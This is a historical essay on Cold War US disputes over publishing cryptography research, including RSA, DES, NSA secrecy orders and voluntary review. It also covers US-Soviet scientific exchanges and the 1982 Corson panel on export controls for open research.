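Security clearances let the government control only people who wanted access to its secrets. Those people had long included nearly everyone who did advanced work in cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the field was largely confined to the National Security Agency (NSA) until the 1970s. Then university researchers without access to secret material began to publish powerful new methods, because banks and businesses were starting to send valuable data between computers.

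### How public-key cryptography works

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, usually a long number. In a traditional cipher, the recipient needs the same key to unscramble the message, so the sender and recipient must share the key secretly beforehand. A government can send keys to its embassies by courier, but a bank could hardly do that for every customer.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed a solution in "New Directions in Cryptography". Each person would have two related keys, one public and one private. Anyone could scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key could unscramble it. The paper also described how two strangers could agree on a secret key while others listened. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had separately thought of exchanging keys in public. None of the three had a practical two-key cipher,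 but in April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced one, now known as RSA.

RSA relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product seems to be very hard. The method works the same way with small numbers:

1. The recipient chooses the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get the modulus, 33.
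2. She subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results: 2 × 10 = 20. She picks a public exponent, 3, that shares no factor with 20. Her private exponent is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20.
3. She publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret.
4. To send her the message 4, someone calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
5. She calculates 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

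An eavesdropper who knows 33, 3 and 31 can find the private exponent by splitting 33 into its primes. This is easy for 33 but not for a hundred-digit number. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* (1983), the mathematician Susan Landau explained that a computer could test whether a fifty-digit number was prime within fifteen seconds, but the best known methods could not feasibly factor the product of two such primes. RSA can also be run in reverse to sign messages. The sender scrambles a message with her private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that it came from her.

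### Why strong ciphers worried the agency

NSA officials thought published research threatened both of the agency's jobs, breaking foreign codes and protecting American ones. Foreign governments might learn that their ciphers were weak and replace them. The House Committee on Government Operations recorded a second fear, that academics might publish principles similar to those in American government ciphers and so help others attack those ciphers.

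Such harm could come much faster than harm from a published weapon design, because a cipher needs no plutonium or special factories. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, told Congress that microprocessors let people turn almost abstract ideas about ciphers into working machines overnight. He was arguing against trying to separate theory from applications, but his point also supported the agency's view that theory could be dangerous.

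### The key length of the Data Encryption Standard

The first public dispute was about a cipher that the government was promoting. The National Bureau of Standards wanted one standard cipher that government agencies could use for unclassified data and businesses could use as well. IBM designed it, and the Bureau issued it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977. DES used a single shared key, as traditional ciphers did, and its critics thought the key was too short.

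An attacker can always try every possible key, and each bit removed from a key halves the number to try. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), which draws on a declassified NSA history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the DES key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, which left 1/256 as many keys as 64 bits. Diffie and Hellman campaigned unsuccessfully for a stronger standard. A National Bureau of Standards report on a DES workshop shows that some other participants also considered 56 bits too short.

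In April 1978 the Senate intelligence committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient but had not tampered with the design of the algorithm. The following January the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, called the charge that his agency had weakened DES "totally false". His denial was misleading at best, because a shorter key makes it easier to try every possibility. But the agency trusted DES enough to approve it for some classified information. Inman later told Stanford Magazine that the aim had been to protect companies and individuals against everyone except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

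### The Meyer letter

On Inman's first day as NSA director, in July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference on information theory at Cornell University. Meyer argued that the arms export rules covered articles on encryption and that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. Reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied any involvement, and the Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

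The letter still led Rivest, on the advice of MIT's lawyers, to temporarily stop mailing out the RSA paper. *Scientific American* had just described the paper, and the three inventors had offered a copy to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. 7,000 people asked for one.

Hellman consulted John Schwartz, Stanford's lawyer, who concluded that publishing would be lawful but could not rule out a prosecution. As Hellman recalled, Schwartz said Stanford would defend him but could not go to jail for him. Schwartz also advised against letting the students Merkle and Stephen Pohlig present their own papers, partly because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal costs. Hellman gave the talks on 10 October 1977 with the two students standing beside him, and no one was prosecuted.

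In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. It thought a narrower review requirement with procedural safeguards might be lawful. Inman disagreed with the opinion, and the government did not publish it. A House subcommittee released it in 1980, so for almost two years researchers had worked under the threat of enforcement that the government's own lawyers thought would be unlawful.

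### The secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai

The agency had firmer legal power over inventors who applied for patents. On 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order on a cipher device he had developed with a federal research grant. If he disclosed how it worked, he could go to prison for two years and be fined $10,000. The order also required him to list everyone he had sent his technical report to. He could not be sure who they were, because the department's secretary might have sent copies to anyone who asked, and he worried that naming colleagues would draw them into the case.

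The university's chancellor protested, newspapers took up the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June. Inman said that a middle-level employee had made the decision and that the material was already in the open literature. He added that there would have been no order if Davida had simply published in academic journals. The law therefore put researchers who sought patents at greater risk of such an order than those who only published, although either route could reveal the same idea to foreign readers.

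Around the same time, the agency obtained an order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios that Carl Nicolai and several colleagues had invented. Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. Inman said his reviewers had disagreed about the device and that he had chosen to "err on the side of national security". The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978 and later granted the patent. Inman complained that the inventors' publicists had used the order to promote the scrambler as good enough to worry the NSA.

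After these cases, Inman required a board of senior staff to agree before the NSA requested a secrecy order. The agency also reviewed its old orders and cancelled 62 in one year. By 1980 it had seven left, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

### The quarrel over research grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, had supported Rivest and Davida. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. NSF staff replied that they had checked two years earlier and found no directive that covered research. They agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals but not to consider the proposals' security implications, though three weeks later one of the visitors wrote as though they had agreed to both.

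Reviewing proposals was a poor way to spot dangerous research. The NSA had seen and approved Rivest's funding application before he helped invent RSA. According to an NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine, the wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Any attempt to control basic research through funding faces this problem, because applicants often do not know what they will discover.

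In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his proposed research. *Science* reported that this was apparently the first time the foundation had refused money for reasons unrelated to merit. Inman telephoned Adleman the next day and said that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself. In 1978 the foundation's previous director had suggested that the NSA start a small unclassified research programme at universities, with a budget of $2 million to $3 million.

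Adleman refused the offer because he feared that the NSA might classify his results or cut off his funding if he objected. He eventually received an NSF grant. Both agencies then funded cryptography, and by 1983 the NSA had supported four projects. Landau found that cryptology proposals to the NSF had grown by ten percent, as fast as those in other areas of theoretical computer science. This suggests that the quarrel did not drive many people out of the field, though two years was a short time to judge by.

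### Inman's appeal and the researchers' reply

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. An internal panel had offered him three options: do nothing, seek a new law or rely on voluntary restraint. He sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon controls. His bill was "dead on arrival", according to the agency's history.

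In a public speech in January 1979, Inman warned that academic codebreaking might duplicate some of the NSA's successes, leading foreign targets to improve their ciphers. He suggested that any new restriction cover only a "central core" of critical information. Under his proposal, the government would have to prove its case in court and compensate anyone who lost money. These terms were more generous to researchers than those of the Invention Secrecy Act.

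Inman told Congress in March 1980 that none of the ideas published so far was new to the government. His staff worried more about what the same researchers might discover over the next ten years. He also said that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country had lost information because of publication. He could not describe these cases in public, so his critics could not judge how serious the losses were or whether academic papers had caused them.

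Hellman replied that the important targets were already out of reach. He argued that only poorer countries still lacked secure equipment, and that they were catching up. He cited the historian David Kahn's estimate that the NSA could break only 4 percent of the messages it intercepted. But Kahn was an outsider, and even a small share of messages could contain much of the valuable intelligence.

Hellman's stronger argument was that the United States had the most to lose from weak ciphers because it was the most computerised country. Landau gives an example from 1972–73, when the Soviet Union used information from tapped telephone calls to and from the Department of Agriculture to help it buy record amounts of American grain. Davida thought the danger from unprotected private communications was greater than any danger from academic papers. Both sides were therefore making claims about national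 security, and neither could measure the harm the other's policy would do.

### How voluntary review worked

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. It had eight members from academia, including Davida, and one from the NSA, the agency's general counsel Daniel Schwartz. Schwartz told the group that it could make progress only if it provisionally accepted, without seeing the evidence, that publication could sometimes endanger national security. In May 1980 the members voted seven to one to consider a system for restraining publication, without committing to adopt it.

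Early in 1981 they approved a two-year trial of voluntary prepublication review. The NSA would announce which kinds of papers it wanted to see, reply promptly and explain any requested changes as fully as secrecy allowed. Before asking to delete part of a paper or stop its publication, the NSA would consult an advisory panel of people with security clearances. It did not have to follow the panel's advice.

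Davida dissented and wrote that the NSA should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". In July 1981, an NSF advisory panel called the plan unnecessary and unprecedented, and predicted that it would make American researchers less able and less willing to stay at the forefront of the field. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, encouraged its authors to take part but did not check whether they did. The American Mathematical Society relayed the NSA's requests without endorsing them.

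In an early count, the NSA had received 35 papers and suggested minor changes to two. Landau reported in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the total had passed 500 by January 1988. The agency would no longer give exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had withheld work at its request. Landau found that relations between the agency and academic computer scientists had become fairly comfortable, although some scientists still thought that even voluntary review discouraged research.

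These numbers suggest that the direct burden on authors was light, but they do not count authors who never sent in their papers or who avoided sensitive subjects. There is also no public evidence that the changes protected American intelligence. The NSA did see hundreds of papers early, which may have been its main benefit.

Formal review was also less secretive than the informal pressure that preceded it. In March 1980 Cipher Deavours, an editor of *Cryptologia*, told Congress that NSA officials had kept three articles out of the journal in three years. One was his own, on how Polish mathematicians had broken the German Enigma cipher machine before the Second World War. He had sent it to the agency as a courtesy, and about three months later an official asked him not to publish it because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to comply but wanted a decent reason.

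The voluntary system lasted about a decade. Inman told Stanford Magazine that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. The system depended on a small group of researchers who were willing to cooperate with one agency, and the National Academies doubted in 1982 that it would suit many other fields.

### The 1987 order on zero-knowledge proofs

The voluntary system did not cover patents, and in January 1987 a secrecy order again applied to research that was already public. The research was by Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, who had found a practical way to prove one's identity without revealing the secret that proves it. Researchers call this a zero-knowledge proof.

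In a simplified version, a cardholder has a secret number and publishes the remainder when its square is divided by a large modulus. In each round, she picks a new random number and sends the remainder of its square. The shop then unpredictably asks for either the random number or its product with the secret, and checks the answer by squaring it. An impostor can prepare for either request but not both, so he has a one-half chance of failing each round and less than one chance in a million of surviving 20. The shop never learns the secret, because in each round it sees only the random number or the product.

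The inventors applied for an American patent in July 1986. The application mentioned potential military uses, so the Patent Office had to send it to all the defence agencies. The Army requested a secrecy order, which the office imposed on 6 January 1987, three days before the deadline. By then the inventors had spoken about the work in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at two conferences in California. The order still required them to warn every American who had heard about the work and to report every foreigner who had.

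Shamir told the organisers of a coming conference in New York about the order. Scientists at Bell Laboratories made telephone calls, and a *New York Times* reporter prepared a story. The order was withdrawn two days after word reached the NSA, officially because the inventors were not Americans. Shamir believed that the NSA had arranged the withdrawal and publicly thanked its staff, though the agency would not comment. Landau thought the NSA had a motive to intervene, because a public fight might have ended the voluntary cooperation that brought it so many papers. Shamir gave his talk on 26 May to about 300 computer scientists.

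### Britain's secret discovery

In December 1997 Britain's codebreaking agency, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), revealed that its staff had invented public-key cryptography before the Americans. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible. Clifford Cocks devised essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson devised a key-exchange method like Diffie and Hellman's in 1974. GCHQ had kept this work secret for more than two decades.

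The NSA may have known about public-key cryptography even earlier. Computer scientist Steven Bellovin suspects that the agency's version grew out of work on electronic locks for nuclear weapons, according to the University of Illinois' *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. This is only an informed guess, based on a partly declassified memo. If he is right, it would support Inman's statement that the published ideas were not new to the government.

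The British case is unusually good evidence of how quickly secret research can be rediscovered, because the dates are known and the American researchers had no access to the secret work. They reached Ellis's idea about six years after he did and Cocks's method less than four years after him. The MIT group started from Diffie and Hellman's published paper, so RSA might have taken longer if that paper had stayed secret. But Merkle was already working along similar lines, and no American order could have stopped researchers abroad. Suppressing Diffie and Hellman's paper would probably have delayed public-key cryptography by a few years at most.

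The harm Inman had feared also came more slowly than he expected. Decades later, he told Stanford Magazine that there had been little demand for strong encryption outside governments, so less foreign traffic became unreadable than the agency had projected. Hellman noted that people who did use good ciphers often made mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages. Only insiders could check Inman's account, but he had little reason to play down a danger he had once warned about. He had also come to share Hellman's concern about weak protection for private computers, and said that in hindsight he would have asked how quickly researchers could make good ciphers available to industry.

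In the 1990s the government tried again to limit the spread of strong encryption. It kept strict export controls on encryption products and in 1993 proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but give the government access to spare keys. Few customers wanted the chip, and foreign firms could sell the encryption that American firms could not export. In 1996 the National Research Council treated protecting banks, power grids and telephone networks as a matter of national security in its own right. Its panel also called for looser export controls, as Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* reported. By then the NSA had begun helping private companies secure their communications, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), even though this could make some of its targets' communications harder to read. In January 2000 the government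 lifted most of the export restrictions.

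## What did each side gain from US–Soviet scientific exchanges?

From 1958, the United States admitted Soviet scientists under formal agreements in return for access to Soviet universities and institutes. Reviewing papers before publication could not control what these visitors learned by working in American laboratories. Both governments bargained over the visits, and Americans argued for almost thirty years about which country gained more.

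### The agreements and their numbers

William Lacy of the State Department and Georgy Zarubin, the Soviet ambassador, signed the first exchange agreement on 27 January 1958, covering culture and education as well as science. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) explains that the Soviet government gave priority to visits connected with technology. The American government often withheld approval for these visits to make Moscow accept more cultural exchanges.

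In July 1959 the two countries' academies of sciences made their own agreement. The American academy was an honorary and advisory body with no laboratories, whereas the Soviet academy ran the institutes that did almost all the country's basic research. This difference affected whom each academy sent, according to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (1976) by Robert Byrnes, a historian who took part in the exchanges. The Soviet academy picked fields in which the Soviet Union was weak and assigned scientists to learn about them abroad, while the American academy wanted to help any competent scholar who was interested in going.

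The first lists of fields reflect this difference. Both academies asked for visits on cancer, organ transplants and influenza. The Soviet list also included automatic control, gas dynamics, metallurgy and information theory, all of which had industrial or military uses. The Americans asked to study lakes, weather prediction and the conditioned reflexes of primates.

A committee of American universities ran a separate exchange, mainly for graduate students and young scholars. The International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX) took it over in 1969.

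In May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on science and technology, one of eleven such agreements that decade. About 150 people took part in its working groups in 1973, but by 1975 only one American scientist had begun research in the Soviet Union under the agreement. A Congressional Research Service report (1977) includes a more favorable assessment of joint ocean research, where an agreement seems to have made it much easier for Soviet scientists to join POLYMODE, a large study of ocean eddies.

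The figures below come from the National Research Council, from Byrnes, and from Mikhail Tsypkin's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation that argued for tighter controls. A person-month is one visitor staying for one month.

| Programme | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Academies of sciences | 1962–63 | About 90 person-months a year planned in each direction |
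| Academies of sciences | Mid-1970s | Up to 167 person-months a year in each direction |
| Academies of sciences | Early 1980s | 50 person-months a year in each direction |
| IREX and its predecessor | 1958–83 | 1,742 Americans and 1,770 Soviets |
| Agreements between government agencies | Late 1970s | Nearly 1,000 Soviet visitors a year |

These were small numbers for the United States, where more than 150,000 foreign students and scholars were studying in 1974–75 alone.

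### How each side screened visitors

Under the 1959 agreement, the sending academy had to give at least three months' notice of what its scientists wanted to study and which institutions they hoped to visit. American officials used this time to vet the Soviet scientists. Soviet scholars needed a waiver under the 1952 immigration law to get a visa, and the State Department consulted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

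US officials tried to keep Soviet visitors to agreed fields, as their response to a series of requests in 1962 shows. McGrath recounts in *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange*, an article for the CIA's internal journal, that Soviet officials had refused to include automation specialists in that year's exchange agreement. Soviet scientists and officials then asked separately to visit computing centres at New York University and the University of Illinois, a computer conference in Los Angeles and an IBM site. An economist proposed a long tour of places that used computers for planning. The State Department treated the requests as a coordinated attempt to get around the agreement. It delayed or refused most of them and limited the economist to a short tour of university centres that did unclassified work.

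Each government refused a significant minority of the other's nominees. According to Byrnes, the American government refused 47 of 457 Soviet nominations to the programme for young scholars between 1958 and 1969 (about 10 percent), and the Soviet government refused 55 of 390 American ones (14 percent). American universities could not place another 39 Soviet nominees, mostly because nobody there could supervise their projects, such as building railway engines.

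The State Department usually refused people whose fields were close to military technology. The Soviet government mainly refused Americans who wanted to study politically sensitive subjects, including Soviet foreign policy, the economy and religion. It told one applicant who was interested in land rents on collective farms to read Khrushchev's speeches instead.

The Americans sometimes retaliated. In 1961 the Soviet education ministry rejected an American nuclear physicist and then nominated two of its own. The university committee offered to take both if the ministry would accept an American the next year. When the ministry did not reply, the committee rejected both nominees. The ministry placed every American nominee the following year, though relations between the two countries were also improving.

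### The tokamak check and other scientific gains

Among visits to Soviet laboratories, one by a British team brought the clearest scientific benefit. In 1968 Lev Artsimovich, who led fusion research at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, reported that a machine called T-3 had heated its fuel to about ten million degrees. T-3 was a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Western machines had performed much worse, and many Western physicists doubted the result. The Soviet team had measured the temperature indirectly, and a few very fast electrons could have made the whole plasma seem hotter than it was.

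Physicists from the Culham laboratory in England had a more direct method, and Artsimovich invited them to use it. In 1969 they took their equipment to Moscow and fired a laser through the plasma. Electrons scatter the light, and faster electrons shift its wavelength more, so a hotter plasma spreads the light over a wider range of wavelengths. The measurements confirmed the Soviet claim, and the team published them in *Nature* that November. Princeton University soon converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak, and other laboratories built their own.

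This visit was possible because the three countries had declassified much of their fusion research in the late 1950s. The Soviet result was already public but had not persuaded sceptics. Without the visit, Western laboratories would probably have had to build a tokamak to find out whether Artsimovich was right. The visit was a British–Soviet collaboration, so it is evidence for the value of scientific visits in general rather than for the American agreements.

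Byrnes reports that American mathematicians and physicists benefited from the US programmes, sometimes significantly, and that doctors learned from Soviet research on high blood pressure, immunology and blood diseases. He does not trace particular discoveries to particular visits. A 1985 White House comparison also suggests there was something to learn. It rated Soviet mathematics, theoretical physics and laser physics as comparable to American work, but Soviet computer science and molecular biology as weaker.

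Americans also learned from the visits how Soviet science worked and which researchers were worth following. Coriden's *The Intelligence Hand in East-West Exchange Visits*, another article for the CIA's journal, says the visits gave the intelligence agencies access to places that Americans had not seen before. Negotiators insisted on an equivalent visit in return for each Soviet one, and so learned which sites Soviet officials most wanted to hide.

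### Soviet visitors and weapons research

Coriden noticed that Soviet specialists learned some Western methods on visits even though they could already have read about them. They seem to have needed to see a method in use before adopting it. This supports the view that a visit could transfer know-how even when the host had published everything.

In 1962 the laser physicist Yuri Popov visited Harvard and other American universities. In *Unfair Exchange*, the CIA article McGrath was replying to, Wylie thought the visit had plainly harmed the United States. An American host reported that Popov was fascinated by a laser that could burn through six razor blades. Another American said that Popov read every new publication on lasers and wanted to buy American ruby crystals, which were better than Soviet ones.

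Wylie did not show that Popov obtained anything secret. He assumed that every visiting Soviet scientist was an agent, reasoning that Moscow would not have let them travel otherwise. He also underestimated what Americans might learn in return. Two physicists at Popov's institute, Nikolai Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov, shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics for research that led to the laser.

Sergei Gubin's case is more troubling. He came from the Moscow Institute of Physical Engineering, which was known for training military researchers. In 1976 and 1977 he studied fuel-air explosives at the University of Michigan under a professor who advised the US Navy on them. These weapons spread a cloud of fuel in the air and then detonate it. Tsypkin says Gubin kept working on such weapons after he returned home.

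Tsypkin's only source for this case and two similar cases is a letter that Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, published in *Science* in January 1982. Carlucci was also campaigning against the exchanges, so his letter is not independent confirmation. Tsypkin does not explain what Gubin learned beyond the published research, or whether it improved a Soviet weapon. If Gubin was already working on fuel-air explosives, the visit may have helped him without changing the Soviet programme much. Still, if the basic facts are right, the screening failed badly, because it let a researcher from a military training institute study a weapons technology with a Navy consultant.

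The other two cases are weaker. Kirill Rozhdestvenskiy, from a shipbuilding institute in Leningrad, went to Michigan in 1979 to study aircraft that fly very close to the ground, a subject that interested the Soviet military. Talis Bachman, an Estonian psychologist visiting Vanderbilt University, studied how people work with machines and attended a demonstration of Pentagon-funded work. Research like his can help engineers design cockpit displays, but it also has many civilian uses.

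Tsypkin blamed these visits partly on the détente of the 1970s, when, he says, the State Department gave visas to almost any Soviet who asked and rarely considered security. This is an exaggeration, since Byrnes found that between 1969 and 1975 the department refused 17 of about 250 nominees in the young scholars' programme, all on security grounds. Tsypkin's criticism fits the agreements between government agencies better, because some agencies did not insist on getting visitors' full details early enough for the intelligence agencies to check them.

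### Were the exchanges reciprocal?

Carlucci complained in his letter, which the National Academies quote, that the exchanges "in the main, have not been reciprocal". Other officials had reached similar conclusions earlier. McGrath reported in the early 1960s that the government's committee thought the Soviet Union might have made a slight net gain from scientific exchanges, except in atomic energy, where the United States had done better. In 1975 Congress's auditors found that the exchange of know-how might favour the Soviet Union. Even Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, complained in 1978 that Moscow regularly told American hosts that their invited scientists could not come and asked them to accept substitutes.

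In the academy's 1977 review, a panel led by Carl Kaysen of Princeton agreed that Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned. But after surveying more than 100 American participants, the panel concluded that the programme was worthwhile, especially because it kept Americans informed about Soviet science. The panel was not very worried about sensitive technology, because the academies' programme concentrated on basic research.

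According to the National Research Council, more than 25 American reviews in the 1970s and early 1980s broadly agreed that very little military technology had leaked through the exchanges, mostly because the two countries had hardly cooperated in militarily important fields. The council belongs to the institution that ran the academies' exchange, so it had an interest in defending that exchange. Participants who had enjoyed their visits were not neutral either. However, government critics of the exchanges cited individual cases and lists of institutions without measuring the overall loss.

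The two sides also disagreed because they were counting different benefits. Most Americans in the university programmes up to 1975 went to study Russian history, literature or politics, and only about 10 percent were scientists. The vast majority of the Soviet visitors were scientists, so the Soviet Union was bound to gain more scientific knowledge. In return, the United States got specialists who had lived in the Soviet Union and worked in its libraries. Admiral Inman, the former director of the National Security Agency, said in 1983 that the exchanges were an important source of such people for the intelligence agencies and the diplomatic service. Tsypkin accepted that this served the national interest.

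But the exchange was unequal even by this standard. By 1975 the Soviet government had admitted no American to study how the Communist Party or the central government worked, and many American scholars did not bother to apply. American universities, meanwhile, placed every Soviet nominee in the humanities and social sciences.

### The boycott over Sakharov

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the expansion of the exchanges. The following month the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. Sakharov, a hydrogen bomb designer who had become a leading dissident, was a foreign associate of the US National Academy of Sciences. In February 1980 the academy's council suspended joint seminars, workshops and new projects with Soviet scientists for six months, and it kept extending the suspension until 1985.

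Tsypkin writes that the academy cancelled its federally funded exchange programme, but the National Research Council reports that individual scientists continued to visit. The council left the decision to each scientist's conscience. The academies' exchange fell to 50 person-months a year, but the National Research Council attributes this to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, so the fall is not a measure of the boycott.

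The US government let the general exchange agreement expire after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. When Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, Ronald Reagan let the agreements on science and technology, space and energy lapse too. The State Department also became stricter about visas. Some American hosts protested that they would gain more from the visits than their Soviet guests would, because their own work was already in print while their guests' research was largely unknown in the West.

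These measures did not end the occupation of Afghanistan or free Sakharov. By 1985 the academy's council had concluded that its contacts in Moscow were too weak to help persecuted scientists. The academy resumed the broader programme that year, while Sakharov was still in exile. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, let him return to Moscow in December 1986. Foreign protests may have contributed to that decision, but there is little reason to think that suspending workshops was decisive.

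The security benefits are also uncertain. Tighter visa rules probably kept out some visitors like Gubin, but the Corson panel judged in 1982 that open scientific contact accounted for very little of the technology the United States was losing. Tsypkin suggests the stricter policy may have forced Moscow to accept more Americans who studied contemporary Soviet affairs, but according to Byrnes's records, Moscow had already begun to accept them in 1973–74, when relations were good.

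The academy exempted arms control from its boycott. Specialists from the two academies met in June 1981 to plan private talks on nuclear weapons. They held the first full meeting in January 1982 and had met 30 times by 2004. The talks allowed scientists to discuss technical problems while official relations were poor. They built on more than twenty years of contact through the exchanges and the Pugwash conferences, private meetings between scientists from both sides that began in 1957.

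The effect of this contact on policy is harder to show. Soviet physicists did gain influence under Gorbachev. In an obituary of Evgeny Velikhov, who trained at the Kurchatov Institute, von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues call him the most important technical contributor to Gorbachev's efforts to end the nuclear arms race. These Americans and Soviets knew him well and may have been generous, but their working relationship with him is evidence that scientific contacts between the two countries had lasted.

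## What did the Corson panel find in 1982, and what did it recommend?

Only a small share of the foreign scientists who met American researchers came through formal exchanges. Many more came to conferences or studied at American universities, and before 1980 the government rarely tried to apply its export rules to these contacts. When it began to, the resulting dispute led the National Academy of Sciences to set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University.

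### Disputes over conferences and campuses

In February 1980 the American Vacuum Society held an international meeting on magnetic bubble memory, which stores computer data in tiny magnetised spots. According to Physics Today's *FBI upsets AVS by arresting East German at meeting*, it was the first open scientific meeting to which the Commerce Department applied its export rules. Five days before the meeting, the department told the organisers that discussing technical data with foreigners counted as exporting it. Organisers and speakers without a licence risked heavy fines and up to ten years in prison. The society withdrew its invitations to scientists from the Soviet Union, Hungary, Poland and China, and other foreigners had to promise in writing not to "re-export" what they learned. The same month, the State Department refused visas to eight Soviet scientists who wanted to attend a laser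 fusion meeting.

The society then asked the government to exempt talks at any meeting the public could attend. The Commerce Department exempted such talks only if the material had appeared in print or soon would. The society argued that companies rarely revealed manufacturing details at conferences because their competitors were listening. John Vossen, a former president of the society, told Physics Today that meetings would "just dry up" if societies had to act as "cops and censors".

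Universities ran into similar trouble. In autumn 1980 the Commerce Department told Cornell to guarantee that an Eastern European visitor to its electrical engineering department would learn only what was already public. Cornell would also need a licence to discuss government- or industry-sponsored research with the visitor. The university thought these conditions would be hard to enforce and unfair to the visitor, so it withdrew the invitation.

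In December 1980 the director of the Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, which paid for research on faster chips, suggested that export rules might cover the programme's unclassified results and proposed that only American citizens and immigrants should work on its projects. The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested to three cabinet secretaries in February 1981. Their letter warned that professors would not be able to lecture on these subjects with a foreign student in the room (National Academy of Sciences, *Letter from Five University Presidents*, 1982).

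The programme's director had assumed that officials could leave basic research free while normally refusing permission to publish on chip design, manufacturing techniques and software. The presidents replied that no useful engineering course could separate basic research from these subjects. They thought classifying the whole programme was the only realistic way to contain the research, but that doing so would be self-defeating because most university scientists would change fields. They suggested that the Pentagon keep the most sensitive work in its own classified laboratories. Wallerstein reports that a Pentagon task force later recommended leaving basic research uncontrolled, classifying technology that had only defence uses, and applying export rules to the research in between.

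In December 1981 the State Department asked four universities to limit a visiting Soviet robotics expert, N. V. Umnov, to theoretical work and to keep him away from all Pentagon-funded research, even if it was unclassified. Stanford refused to receive him on those terms.

By January 1982 senior defence and intelligence officials had joined the argument. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, published his complaint about Soviet exchange visitors, and Admiral Inman, now deputy director of the CIA, addressed the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Inman (1982), in *Classifying Science*, proposed that scientific reviewers consider possible harm to the nation both before a project began and before its results were published. His examples of sensitive fields included computers, lasers, manufacturing methods and crop forecasts. He noted that academics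 already let companies that funded their research limit what they published. He also argued that officials often could not explain their reasons publicly, because the explanation might be more sensitive than the research, but that congressional committees could check those reasons in secret.

William Carey, the association's executive officer, replied that this was open-ended censorship and that intelligence staff would probably search research proposals for key words. He accepted secrecy for a few clearly defined subjects, such as nuclear weapons, but otherwise preferred "security by achievement" to "security by concealment".

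The academy decided to set up the Corson panel in February, so the largest dispute, that August, was not a cause. As the panel was finishing its work, the Defense Department objected to papers at an optics meeting in San Diego with less than ten days' notice, and authors withdrew more than 150 of the 626. Early the next year, Corson wrote in *What price security?* that many of these papers now seemed likely to appear in the published proceedings after all. If so, the department's objection had held back far more papers than necessary.

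### What the intelligence agencies showed the panel

The panel had 19 members, including a former under secretary of defense, a former director of the National Security Agency, four executives of high-technology companies and six current or former university presidents. Its conclusions were unanimous. The FBI, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave the whole panel secret briefings. Six members with the highest clearances also met intelligence officials twice and wrote a separate report, and the academy published an unclassified version of it.

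Inman (1982) gave the best-known figure in *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, telling a Senate subcommittee that Soviet and East European intelligence services had made about 70 percent of the Soviet Union's acquisitions of militarily useful Western technology. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations, such as the trade ministry. Scientists and students on exchanges accounted for "only a small percentage".

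Inman did not explain how the agencies reached this estimate, which grouped acquisitions by who collected them rather than by where they came from. Soviet intelligence officers gathered open material as well as secrets, so the 70 percent could include some university research. The figure is therefore better evidence of an organised Soviet collection effort than of very little leakage from universities.

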